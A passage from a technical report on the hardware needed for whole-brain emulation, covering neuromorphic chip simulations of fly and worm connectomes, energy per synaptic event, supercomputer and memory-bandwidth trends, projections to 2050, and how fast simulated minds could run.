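Communication between chips may be too slow to allow that speed for some kinds of wiring. Suppose each neuron fires once per biological second and has 111 targets scattered at random across the machine. At 20 times real time, sending a separate four-byte message to each target would take about 10 terabytes per second, twice the rated capacity of the links between chips. The claim is therefore more plausible for networks with mostly local connections. Intel also describes the machine as "not intended for neuroscience modeling".

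Memory capacity limits Hala Point much more than speed does. It can process 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, nearly four times as many as a real-time simulation of a human brain would need at one spike per neuron per second. Its memory can deliver 16 petabytes per second, about nine times the earlier estimate for a human-scale simulation. But it can store only one of every 780 synapses in a human brain.

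### The fly connectome on Loihi 2

The most demanding test of neuromorphic hardware on a real brain's wiring uses the fruit fly. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved a point-neuron model that Shiu and colleagues had tested against living flies onto Intel's chips. The connectome has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The team merged synapses that join the same two neurons, leaving 15 million connections.

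The main difficulty was *fan-in*, the number of inputs a neuron receives. Most fly neurons have a modest number, but one has 10,356, and each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses. In the team's first layout, a firing neuron sent one message to each core that held any of its targets, and the core stored a list of those targets. This minimized messages but used so much memory that the network needed 20 chips. Even then, the team had to limit the most heavily connected neurons to 4,096 inputs.

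A second layout saved memory by sending more messages. All connections in the model have the same delay, and many have the same strength, so several inputs to a neuron can share one memory entry. The team limited strengths to whole numbers from −256 to 255, and the largest number of entries any neuron needed fell from 10,356 to 165. The complete connectome then fit on 12 chips. However, a firing neuron has to send a separate message for every connection, and the synapses can't learn independently because changing a shared entry would change every connection that uses it.

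The table gives the real-time factor at different firing rates. Brian 2 and STACS are simulators for conventional processors.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2 | STACS | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 (sugar test) | 4.4 | 2.7 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 4.8 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 8.4 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
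| 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 25.7 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

In the sugar test, about 20 taste neurons received constant stimulation and only 0.3% of the network fired. Loihi 2 was 82 times faster than Brian 2 with 0.1-millisecond steps and about 350 times faster with 1-millisecond steps, though the larger figure partly reflects the coarser steps. For the other rows, the team made every neuron fire at random. With the finer steps, Loihi 2 was then only 37 times faster at one spike per second and 2.4 times faster at 40. The chips dropped below real-time speed somewhere above five spikes per second.

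The slowdown probably comes from sending a separate message for each connection, which saved memory but increased message traffic. At 40 spikes per second, the 12 chips handled about 100 million connection events per second, whereas Intel's figures for Hala Point imply that 12 chips should handle about 4 trillion.

Brian 2 is also a weak baseline. A single RTX 4090 graphics card has run the standard one-square-millimetre cortical circuit at a real-time factor of 0.27, almost the same as the 12 Loihi chips at one spike per second. Wang and colleagues put that circuit at about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, 20 times as many synapses as the fly model has. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the circuit's statistically generated wiring is more regular than a fly's, which suits a graphics card. But the card's speed means that the fly result doesn't show neuromorphic chips to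 be faster than the best conventional hardware. A well-optimised run of the fly connectome on a graphics card would be a better test.

### The worm on one chip

Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, simulated all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* on a single Loihi 2 chip. They stimulated two touch neurons, and the simulation covered 300 milliseconds of activity. The chip took 26 milliseconds, nearly 12 times faster than real time, and used 0.013 joules. The standard simulator NEURON took 31 seconds and used 28.5 joules on a Jetson AGX Orin, a low-power Nvidia computer.

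Loihi was therefore about 1,200 times faster than the Jetson and used about 2,200 times less energy. The energy figure understates Loihi's advantage, because Rosen and colleagues subtracted the Jetson's idle power but counted all of Loihi's. However, most of the difference in speed seems to come from overhead on the Jetson. Simulating 302 simple neurons and 3,119 synapses for 15,000 steps takes well under a billion arithmetic operations, which an ordinary processor core could do in about a second.

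The chip also had very little activity to simulate. Only the two stimulated neurons fired, and 16 others changed voltage without firing. Simulating the full network took just 6% longer than simulating the two touch neurons alone. Each step lasted about 1.7 microseconds, close to the 1.8 microseconds that Oh and Lee list for synchronising the cores of one chip. The chip may have spent nearly all its time synchronising its cores, so the result gives little indication of how it would perform with many neurons firing.

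The two simulations agreed reasonably well on spike times but poorly on voltages, whose correlation was 0.43 in the full network. The full worm network used 121 times as much memory as an 18-neuron version, although it had only 17 times as many neurons and 25 times as many synapses. Rosen and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent wiring. Another likely reason is that their software represents the connections as a full table of neuron pairs, most of which have no synapse.

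### Energy per synaptic event

Published energy figures for spiking networks are often too low. Oh and Lee read 17 papers on spiking AI models and found none that reported energy measured on a neuromorphic chip. Thirteen papers multiplied the number of operations by standard values for arithmetic, such as 0.9 picojoules (0.9 × 10^-12 joules) for an addition. This method leaves out the energy for reading each synapse's strength from memory, sending spikes and keeping the chips switched on. Oh and Lee's open-source simulator, SpikeBill, includes this energy, and its estimates for three published models are 30 to 78 times the reported figures.

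In simplified form, its estimate for a run lasting t seconds is

E = Y·e + N·v + M·m + n·P·t

Here Y is the number of synaptic events, N the number of neuron updates and M the number of messages, and e, v and m are the respective energies per event, update and message. The last term is *static power*, the power P that each of n chips draws even when idle.

| Hardware | Energy per synaptic event | Source of the figure |
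|---|---|---|
| Loihi 1 | 24 to 36 picojoules | Calibrated against real chips, synaptic event only |
| Loihi 2 | About 23 picojoules (12 to 36) | Modelled, synaptic event only |
| Loihi 2, fly model at one spike per second | 15,000 to 51,000 picojoules | Calculated from measured run time and typical static power |
| RTX 4090, cortical circuit | 74,000 picojoules | Measured |
| Human brain | About 0.2 picojoules | 20 watts divided by 10^14 events per second |

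Oh and Lee modeled the power use of Intel's Loihi 2 chip on three networks, none of which is a brain model. Intel hasn't published the chip's energy per event, so they scaled down the values for Loihi 1 until the model matched a published measurement of a small driving network. Fitting the model to a second network gave a scaling factor within 15% of that one. For the third network, which removes noise from audio, the measured power was 11 to 22 times what the model predicted.

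The figure for the fly is far higher because it includes static power. An idle Loihi 2 chip draws 0.15 to 0.55 watts. At a typical 0.23 watts, the 12 chips would use about 0.76 joules per simulated second. That is 51,000 picojoules for each of the 15 million connection events, or 15,000 if the merged synapses are counted separately. Wang and colleagues didn't measure energy, so this is an estimate, and the chips' active power would add to it. It suggests that the saving over a good graphics card could be as small as a factor of about 1.5, even though the energy for the synaptic event alone is thousands of times lower.

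Only one direct comparison uses the same biological network. In 2019 Oliver Rhodes and colleagues ran the cortical circuit from the RTX 4090 test in real time on the original SpiNNaker machine, using about 600,000 picojoules per synaptic event. That was competitive with conventional computers then, but the newer RTX 4090 uses about an eighth as much. The result shows that a specialised design can lose its lead when ordinary chips move to newer manufacturing. It doesn't rule out an advantage for SpiNNaker2, because the original SpiNNaker's chips were already old by 2019.

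Hala Point's ratings imply less energy per event than the model does. Dividing 2,600 watts by 380 trillion operations per second gives 6.8 picojoules per operation, which is below the bottom of SpikeBill's range. Perhaps the machine can't reach its peak rate within its power limit. Or the rating may be based on dense AI networks, where a single memory read can supply several synaptic strengths at once. The brain's scattered wiring would rarely allow that.

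### Scaling Hala Point to a human brain

Hala Point is closer to a human brain in neuron count than in synapse count. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 75 Hala Points, with 1.15 billion neurons each, and they would use at most 195 kilowatts. Those 75 machines could store only about 10^13 synapses, a tenth of what the brain needs.

Storing 10^14 synapses would take about 780 machines (10^14 / (1.28 × 10^11)). They would contain 900,000 chips, fill over 100 standard computer racks and use up to 2 megawatts. They would have room for about 900 billion neurons, ten times the number needed. The number of synapses therefore determines the machine's size and power use, because synapses take up the memory and most of the power goes to chips added to provide that memory.

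| Basis for scaling | Hala Points | Chips | Power at 2,600 watts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons | 75 | 86,000 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^14 synapses | 780 | 900,000 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^15 synapses | 7,800 | 9 million | 20 megawatts |
| 10^14 synapses, packed as in the fly run | 21,000 | 24 million | 54 megawatts |

Wang and colleagues use the higher estimate of 10^15 synapses for a human brain, which multiplies everything by ten. The last row uses the capacity achieved in the fly run instead of Intel's rated capacity. The 12 chips in that run held about 4 million synapses each, while Hala Point's rating works out to 111 million per chip. Better software would probably close some of this gap, since the fly model filled only 56% of the memory in its cores. But the fly run also depended on shared memory entries, which a simulated brain couldn't use if its synapses varied individually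 and could change.

According to SpikeBill's values, the 780-machine version, running in real time at one spike per neuron per second, would use about 207 kilowatts of static power, about 29 kilowatts to update all the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, and only 2.3 kilowatts for synaptic events. Making synaptic events more efficient would therefore save little power. Denser memory would save much more, because the same synapses would fit on fewer chips.

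Sending spikes between chips could use even more energy. On a square grid of 900,000 chips, two chips picked at random are on average over 600 links apart. Oh and Lee assume 36 picojoules per link, a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. If every synaptic event needed its own message to a random chip, the messages would use over 2 megawatts. Placing strongly connected neurons close together would greatly reduce this, as would sending a single message and copying it only near its destinations.

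Oh and Lee cite a language model that used 405 millijoules per token (roughly a word) when spread across 24 Loihi 2 chips, nearly seven times the 59 millijoules estimated from a single chip. They attribute much of the extra power to links between chips, embedded processors and connections to the host computer, none of which SpikeBill models. The 2-megawatt figure for simulating a human brain could be too high, since it assumes maximum power throughout, or too low, since it also assumes perfect use of memory and adequate links. The same number of synaptic events would take about 7.4 megawatts on RTX 4090 cards, while a brain uses 20 watts.

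### What the efficiency costs

Neuromorphic chips save energy and time partly by supporting fewer kinds of model. The fly simulation on Loihi 2 used a simpler kind of outside input than the original model, which lowered the firing rates of some neurons. The chip could have let the input act directly on a neuron's voltage, as the original model does, but this would have needed extra memory and a more complicated neuron program. Human pyramidal cells would be harder to fit. The compact model by Spieler and colleagues has about 20 internal variables per neuron, compared with two in the fly model.

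Synapse strengths may not need to be stored with much precision. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that synapses in the rat hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which take fewer than five bits to record. The fly simulation on Loihi 2 used nine bits, but the limited range still forced the team to cap 1,091 unusually strong connections. These were only 0.007% of the total, yet capping them visibly raised the firing rates of a group of neurons. Learning may also need finer steps than storage does, because any change smaller than one step would be lost.

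Small manufacturing differences give each neuron circuit on an analog chip a slightly different threshold and timing, so engineers have to calibrate the circuits one by one. Memristors can also drift after they are set. A network that learns on the chip can adapt to these differences, but an emulation has to start with synaptic strengths measured in a real brain, so every mismatch is a copying error. Random mismatches would largely cancel out across thousands of inputs, but a change in temperature could shift many circuits in the same direction.

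The software is also immature. Rosen and colleagues had to search for settings that made the chip match NEURON, and they expect to repeat the comparison for each new model. Each Loihi 2 chip has only 992 spike counters for about 11,500 fly neurons, and using them slows the simulation considerably. Wang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with the counters on and speed with them off. An emulation connected to a simulated body would need to read out at least some of its activity continuously.

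A chip's designers have to choose which biological details to include before neuroscientists know which ones matter. IBM's TrueNorth chip reached a million neurons in 2014 by limiting each one to 256 inputs, too few to match cortical neurons, which have thousands. If neuropeptides or active dendrites turn out to be essential, SpiNNaker2's programmers could add them in software, though the simulation would run more slowly. An analog chip without circuits for them might need a new design.

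## Hardware trends projected to mid-century

Most hopes for simulating a human brain depend on ordinary chips. By 2050 these chips may do a few hundred times as much arithmetic per watt as they do now, but a brain simulation spends most of its time and energy moving data, and data movement is improving much more slowly. Neuromorphic chips reduce data movement but attract far less investment.

### The machines of late 2026

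The fastest supercomputer on public lists is LineShine, the Chinese machine that ran CerebroSim. TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers every June and November, reported no change in its top ten in November 2026. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever.

The ranking uses the HPL test, which solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Processors do well on it because they use each number many times after fetching it from memory. A second test, HPCG, solves equations in which most coefficients are zero, so processors do little arithmetic on each number and spend most of their time waiting for memory. The table combines speed and power figures from TOP500 with results for older machines from TOP500's *HPCG* (2025).

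| Machine | HPL (10^18 FLOP/s) | Power (megawatts) | HPL, billion FLOP/s per watt | HPCG (10^15 FLOP/s) | HPCG, billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 | 17.4 | 0.59 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 | 14.1 | 0.57 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 29.9 | 15 | 16.0 | 0.54 |

Fugaku first led the ranking in 2020. LineShine is five times as fast on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, and it does no more HPCG arithmetic per watt. The last column is approximate because the power figures come from HPL runs. Fugaku is also hard to beat on HPCG because its designers gave it unusually fast memory relative to its arithmetic speed. Even so, six years of progress in dense arithmetic brought almost no gain in energy efficiency on memory-bound work.

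HPCG is the better guide to brain simulation. LineShine's score is 0.8% of its theoretical peak, close to CerebroSim's 1.1%.

Efficiency has stalled even on HPL. The Green500 ranks the same machines by arithmetic per watt. Its leader in June 2026, a French system called KAIROS, reached 73.3 billion FLOP/s per watt (TOP500), compared with 72.7 billion for the leader in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024). Both use the same Nvidia chip. Nvidia now designs mainly for AI, which needs much less than 64-bit precision, so the Green500 understates recent progress in low-precision arithmetic.

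AI data centres also take most of the new hardware. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI capacity is over 15 million "H100 equivalents", and reports that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the total is around 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second.

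The largest single sites are designed to draw about a gigawatt or more. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, one gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. Together they would perform 7 × 10^20 operations per second and hold 56 petabytes in fast memory, about 30 times the amount needed to store a person's synapses. Companies can therefore already build a machine with enough arithmetic and memory for a model with simple neurons, although it is doubtful how quickly the machine could move the data.

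### Why transistor scaling slowed

Until about 2005, engineers could shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. The energy needed to switch a circuit is roughly CV², where C is its capacitance and V its voltage. When engineers cut every dimension and the voltage by 30%, the capacitance also fell by 30%, so the energy per switch fell to 0.7³, or about a third, of its previous value. Twice as many transistors then fitted in the same area and could switch 1.4 times as fast without making the chip run hotter.

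Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt cut in the switching threshold increases the leak at least tenfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that leakage in CMOS, the standard type of silicon logic, rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to roughly 10% at 100 nanometres. If an H100's 80 billion transistors were the flat type used in that era, they would leak about 520 watts, most of the chip's power budget.

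Engineers responded with the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around the channel on three sides and shuts off current far better. By Ho and colleagues' figures, the same 80 billion transistors would leak only about 0.01 watts as FinFETs. But supply voltages have stayed near 0.7 volts, because a circuit at a much lower voltage switches more slowly and so leaks for longer during each operation.

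Wires don't benefit from shrinking in the same way. Their capacitance per centimetre stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, while chips came to contain kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 600 femtojoules, and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules. At those rates, the ten operations in a typical synaptic event take 1.5 picojoules and reading the synapse's 18 bytes takes 720 picojoules, so arithmetic accounts for only 0.2% of the energy.

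Because voltage has stopped falling, fitting more transistors into the same area and switching them faster produces more heat. The H100 already gives off 700 watts, and *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) reports 690 watts for LineShine's processor. Designers have mostly held clock speeds down to keep chips cool. LineShine's processor runs at 1.55 billion cycles per second, about half the clock speed of a good desktop computer in 2004.

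### What has carried progress since

Much of the later progress came from using fewer bits per number. The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and shorter numbers also take less memory. According to IT-Online, El Capitan is 9.2 times faster on a version of HPL that runs mostly in low precision than on the standard version.

Lower precision helps a brain simulation less. In the earlier example of 18 bytes per synapse, cutting the strength and the two short-term variables to one byte each would save 9 bytes, but the address of the receiving neuron would stay the same length. This would halve the memory and data traffic, provided the coarser numbers didn't disturb learning.

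Specialised circuits help even less. AI chips have units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which works for language models because they apply each stored weight to many words or many users' requests. A spiking simulation needs a synapse's strength only when its neuron fires, and then only once, so these units would be mostly idle. They could speed up models that replace each neuron with a small neural network, such as the one by Spieler and colleagues.

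Stacked memory is more useful. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. Shorter wires use less energy, and having more of them raises bandwidth. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a ten-year outlook for AI hardware, treats three-dimensional stacking as essential for easing the memory wall. Stacking would also help a brain simulator, unless the synapse data is so scattered in memory that the processor discards most of what it reads.

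Companies have also built larger machines, in which spikes have further to travel. *AI+HW 2035* warns that delays and coordination between chips dominate as a model spreads over more of them, and that reliability could be up to 100 times worse if engineers handle it badly. One cause of poor reliability is silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong answer without warning. In a months-long simulation of one person, such an error could permanently alter a synapse.

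### An estimated limit for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how much further the energy efficiency of CMOS chips can improve. They added the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging wires:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Here E is the energy per operation and N the number of transistors that switch, which they also took as the number of wires charged. They gave each quantity a range of plausible best values for a 4-bit operation:

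| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | Landauer limit, raised for reliability |
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and about a tenth switch at once; the top allows for control circuits |
| C, capacitance of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre | Today's value at the top, a tenfold improvement at the bottom |
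| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Lowest practical voltage to the industry's projection |

They then drew random values from these ranges many times over. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16, because a multiplication with four times as many bits takes about 16 times the energy, gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. That is 207 times better than an H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold, and a third of the probability lies outside even that range. (Their published range for wires alone seems to use V where the formula has V², but the headline figure is consistent with the formula.)

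The estimate is a reasonable guide to arithmetic, though the comparison depends on numerical precision. Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip is only about four times faster at 4 bits than at 16, not 16 times. In 4-bit operations, it is roughly 500 times below the limit. Nobody seems to have published a revised estimate since 2023.

The estimate has a more serious gap for brain simulation. Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the long ones to main memory, so a chip could reach their limit and still use nearly as much energy as today's chips to fetch synapse data from memory. They also excluded reversible circuits and designs that compute inside memory.

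Smaller transistors will contribute little of the remaining gain. The 2022 edition of the IRDS, the chip industry's roadmap, projected that the spacing of transistor gates would shrink from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037 and the voltage would fall to 0.6 volts, with no change in wire capacitance. By the formula above, those changes would cut the energy needed to charge wires by a factor of 1.7. Arithmetic per joule on graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that trend continued, it would give a 47-fold gain over the same 15 years, most of which would have to come from better circuit design, lower precision and stacking.

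### The memory wall in numbers

William Wulf and Sally McKee named the memory wall in 1995. They reasoned that even if a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast store on the chip, fetching the other 20% limits the processor's speed once each fetch takes more than five times as long as a calculation. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how the gap between processor and memory speeds has grown since. The last column of the table extends the paper's growth rates by 24 years.

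| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years | Growth by 2050 at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0 times | 60,000 times | 530,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times | 280 times |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 30 times | 57 times |

Gholami and colleagues credit the switch to shorter numbers with a more than tenfold gain in arithmetic speed. Without a tenfold gain from that switch, speed would still have grown about 2.4 times every two years.

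Whether a program benefits from faster arithmetic depends on its *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations it performs per byte it reads. Its top speed is the smaller of two numbers:

speed = min(peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A synaptic event that takes 10 operations on 18 bytes has an intensity of 0.56 operations per byte. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can perform at most 1.9 × 10^12 operations per second on such events, or 0.2% of its peak. This limit is proportional to the chip's memory bandwidth and would not rise with faster arithmetic.

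More detailed neuron models require more arithmetic per byte. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes about 120 operations per 0.1-millisecond step and has about 16 bytes of state, which gives 7.5 operations per byte. If every signal takes at least a millisecond to arrive, the program can advance each neuron ten steps before moving to the next, raising the ratio to 75. An H100 needs nearly 300 to reach its peak speed, so memory would still limit the simulation unless the neurons' state stayed on the chip. Only much finer models, such as those with many chemical reactions per compartment, would benefit fully from faster arithmetic.

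The links between machines are even slower. According to Feng and colleagues, each LineShine node can send only 200 billion bytes per second over the network, a fortieth of what it can read from its fast memory, and a message takes about a microsecond to cross one link. Gholami and colleagues note that such delays have improved even less than bandwidth. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips, not processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

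The memory wall is partly a result of what customers wanted. AI chip designers left out some of the on-chip memory that helps irregular programs and used the space for arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues argue that a chip could give up some peak arithmetic for better memory access. Chipmakers now have a commercial reason to do so, because a language model producing text for one user reads all its weights for every word, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. Brain simulation should benefit from that demand, but less than language models do, because simulating spikes requires irregular memory reads, while language models read memory in long, regular runs.

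A 2025 roadmap from KAIST, a South Korean university, projects that one stack of high-bandwidth memory will transfer 64 terabytes per second in 2038, up from 2 in 2026, while its power use rises from 75 watts to 180. Bandwidth per watt would grow 13-fold, but capacity would grow only about fivefold, to 240 gigabytes. No manufacturer has committed to the later generations of this memory.

### Three projections for 2050

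The projections start from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which performs about 1.8 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second per watt and reads 5.7 gigabytes per second per watt from memory. At an assumed price of $50,000, its 288 gigabytes of memory come to 5.8 gigabytes per $1,000, compared with 2.7 for an H100 at its 2023 price of $30,000. The first row of the table rounds the Blackwell Ultra's figures, and the other rows project from them under three different assumptions.

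| | FLOP/s per watt (16-bit) | Memory bandwidth per watt | Fast memory per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 2 × 10^12 | 6 gigabytes per second | 6 gigabytes |
| 2050, ordinary chips stop at their estimated limit | 2.9 × 10^14 (145 times) | 60 gigabytes per second (10 times) | 20 gigabytes (3 times) |
| 2050, present trends continue | 9.5 × 10^14 (470 times) | 140 gigabytes per second (23 times) | 60 gigabytes (10 times) |
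| 2050, a successor technology matures | 10^16 (5,000 times) | 1,250 gigabytes per second (200 times) | 480 gigabytes (80 times) |

If ordinary chips stop improving, the energy efficiency of arithmetic levels off at Ho and colleagues' typical value. Their paper sets no limit for memory, so the table assumes that a chip uses 2 picojoules for each bit it reads, counting all of its power. That is about a tenth of today's figure and near the bottom of the range they give for sending a bit off a chip. Memory per dollar is assumed to grow by 5% a year.

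If present trends continue, arithmetic per watt doubles every 2.7 years:

2 × 10^12 × 2^(24/2.7) = 9.5 × 10^14

On this path, chips would pass Ho and colleagues' typical limit around 2046, though still within its margin of error. Bandwidth per watt is harder to project, because chips have gained bandwidth partly by using more power. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 read 3 gigabytes per second per watt, and bandwidth per watt has since improved about 1.2 times every two years. The KAIST roadmap implies 1.5 times. The table uses 1.3, which gives a 23-fold improvement over 12 two-year periods. The projected 10% annual growth in memory per dollar is a rough guess, because AI chip prices vary between buyers and memory prices have risen sharply since late 2025.

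A successor technology could take many forms, so its row is little more than an illustration. It assumes reversible circuits that recover 97% of the energy an ordinary chip would lose at its limit, which makes arithmetic about 33 times more efficient. It also assumes that memory is built directly on top of the logic and that memory per dollar grows by 20% a year. Moving a bit along half a millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts takes about 0.05 picojoules, and the table allows 0.1 to include the memory cell. Today's prototypes of reversible and superconducting logic are tiny, and chip technologies have often taken decades to go from laboratory to mass production, so a mature successor by 2050 is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation.

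For simple neurons, the middle column matters most. A real-time simulation that reads 1.8 petabytes per second would need about 300 kilowatts on today's chips, even at full bandwidth. In 2050 it would need 30 kilowatts at the limit of ordinary chips, 13 on present trends, or 1.4 with the successor. Scattered memory access and messages between chips would increase all four figures.

Small errors in the growth rates compound quickly over 24 years. If arithmetic per watt doubled every two years instead of every 2.7, it would improve about 4,100-fold by 2050, and if it doubled every four years, only 64-fold. Memory per dollar would end up nearly three times higher if it grew 15% a year instead of 10%. Bandwidth per watt would improve 9-fold if it grew by a factor of 1.2 every two years, and 130-fold if it grew by a factor of 1.5. The "present trends" row could therefore easily be wrong by a factor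 of five in either direction. The rates have also changed before, since arithmetic per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000.

### Power and money

Larger machines can make up for slow chips only if there is enough electricity to run them. Fifteen million H100s would use about 10 gigawatts, not counting cooling. If AI capacity kept growing 2.5-fold per year while efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, its power use would nearly double annually. Starting from 10 gigawatts, it would exceed the world's present electricity consumption, about 3.5 terawatts on average, in roughly nine years. Growth in capacity therefore has to slow well before mid-century.

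A single brain simulation needs far less power. A government already supplies 42 megawatts to one scientific machine, LineShine, and AI companies build sites that use more than 20 times as much. US industrial customers pay about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so each megawatt used continuously costs roughly $0.9 million per year.

Hardware currently costs more than the electricity to run it. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips become much cheaper but not much more efficient, electricity will set a minimum price for computing.

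Memory is the larger expense for a human-scale model. Storing 1.8 petabytes of synaptic data on chips like the Blackwell Ultra would cost about $300 million today. Under the table's assumptions, the price in 2050 would be about $90 million if ordinary chips stop improving at their limit, $30 million if present trends continue, and $4 million with a successor technology. Governments have paid more than $300 million for supercomputers. At $30 million, a large laboratory could afford to simulate one brain, but few people could afford to run a copy of themselves.

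## How fast a simulated mind could run

By 2050, it looks plausible that a simulated mind could run about ten times faster than a human one. A thousandfold speed-up would need much quicker links between chips, and a millionfold speed-up would need circuits and cooling that nobody knows how to build. Much of the writing about simulated minds assumes that they will think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people.

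### The speeds people assume

In Hanson's imagined economy, the typical em (emulated mind) runs at 1,000 times human speed and is called a kilo-em. Managers and programmers run fast because one quick mind can coordinate many tasks, while retired ems run very slowly because that is cheap. Hanson assumes that an em that thinks twice as fast costs twice as much per hour, from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster, so a thought costs the same at any speed in that range.

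Hanson bases this on the brain's parallelism. A processor that simulates a million neurons has to take them in turn, so spreading those neurons over more processors speeds up the mind without wasting the extra hardware. This works up to what Hanson's chapter *Scales* calls the "top cheap" speed. According to the chapter, nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. Hanson also compares switching times. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, so a program that needed 10,000 circuit cycles to simulate one firing would run about a million times faster than the brain.

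Those circuits are far faster than any processor. LineShine's processor takes about 6.5 microseconds to run 10,000 cycles, which reduces the second estimate to a speed-up of about 3,000. Hanson's chapter adds the condition that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using.

The price of memory sets a lower limit on how slowly an em can usefully run. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an em's speed halves its computing bill but leaves its memory bill unchanged, so slowing down stops being worthwhile once memory is the main cost. Hanson estimated from the prices of the time that the slowest ems would run between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. At that middle speed, an em running since the Big Bang would have experienced about a year.

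On today's AI chips, memory becomes the main cost much sooner. A model with simple neurons needs about 6,250 chips just to hold its synapses, and roughly as many to run at human speed. Slowing it down would save electricity but hardly any hardware, unless its owner moved it to cheaper storage. If the owner used 90 hard disks, each holding 20 terabytes and reading 250 megabytes per second, reading the data for one simulated second would take at least 22 hours. The mind would then run at about a hundred-thousandth of human speed, and scattered reads could make it a hundred times slower. So very slow minds are feasible, but probably only near the top of Hanson's range.

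Hanson also assumes reversible hardware, which loses less energy the more slowly it switches, and expects ems to use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. A simple model shows how this could fit with costs proportional to speed. If a mind of speed s runs on N circuits, each works at a rate proportional to s/N and loses energy per operation in the same proportion. The total cost per hour is then

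aN + b·s²/N

where a is the rent for one circuit and b sets the cost of energy and cooling. The cheapest choice of N makes the two terms equal, and the total comes to 2s√(ab), which is proportional to speed. This matches Hanson's claim that ems spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. But the model breaks down at high speeds, when slow circuits would deliver spikes too late.

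In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers even faster minds. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom uses these speeds as illustrations and doesn't predict when anyone will reach them.

### More copies or more speed

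The owner of an emulation can get 1,000 years of thinking done in one year by running either 1,000 copies at human speed or one copy at 1,000 times human speed. Both need the same amount of arithmetic and read the same amount of data per second. The copies need 1,000 times as much memory, about 1.8 exabytes for simple neurons. They don't have to exchange spikes with one another, so anyone who can build a machine for one mind can run 1,000 minds by building 1,000 machines. The single fast mind's spikes have to arrive in a thousandth of the time they take at human speed.

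Copies are less useful when each step of a task depends on the last. If a fraction p of a project can be divided among n workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the project finishes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

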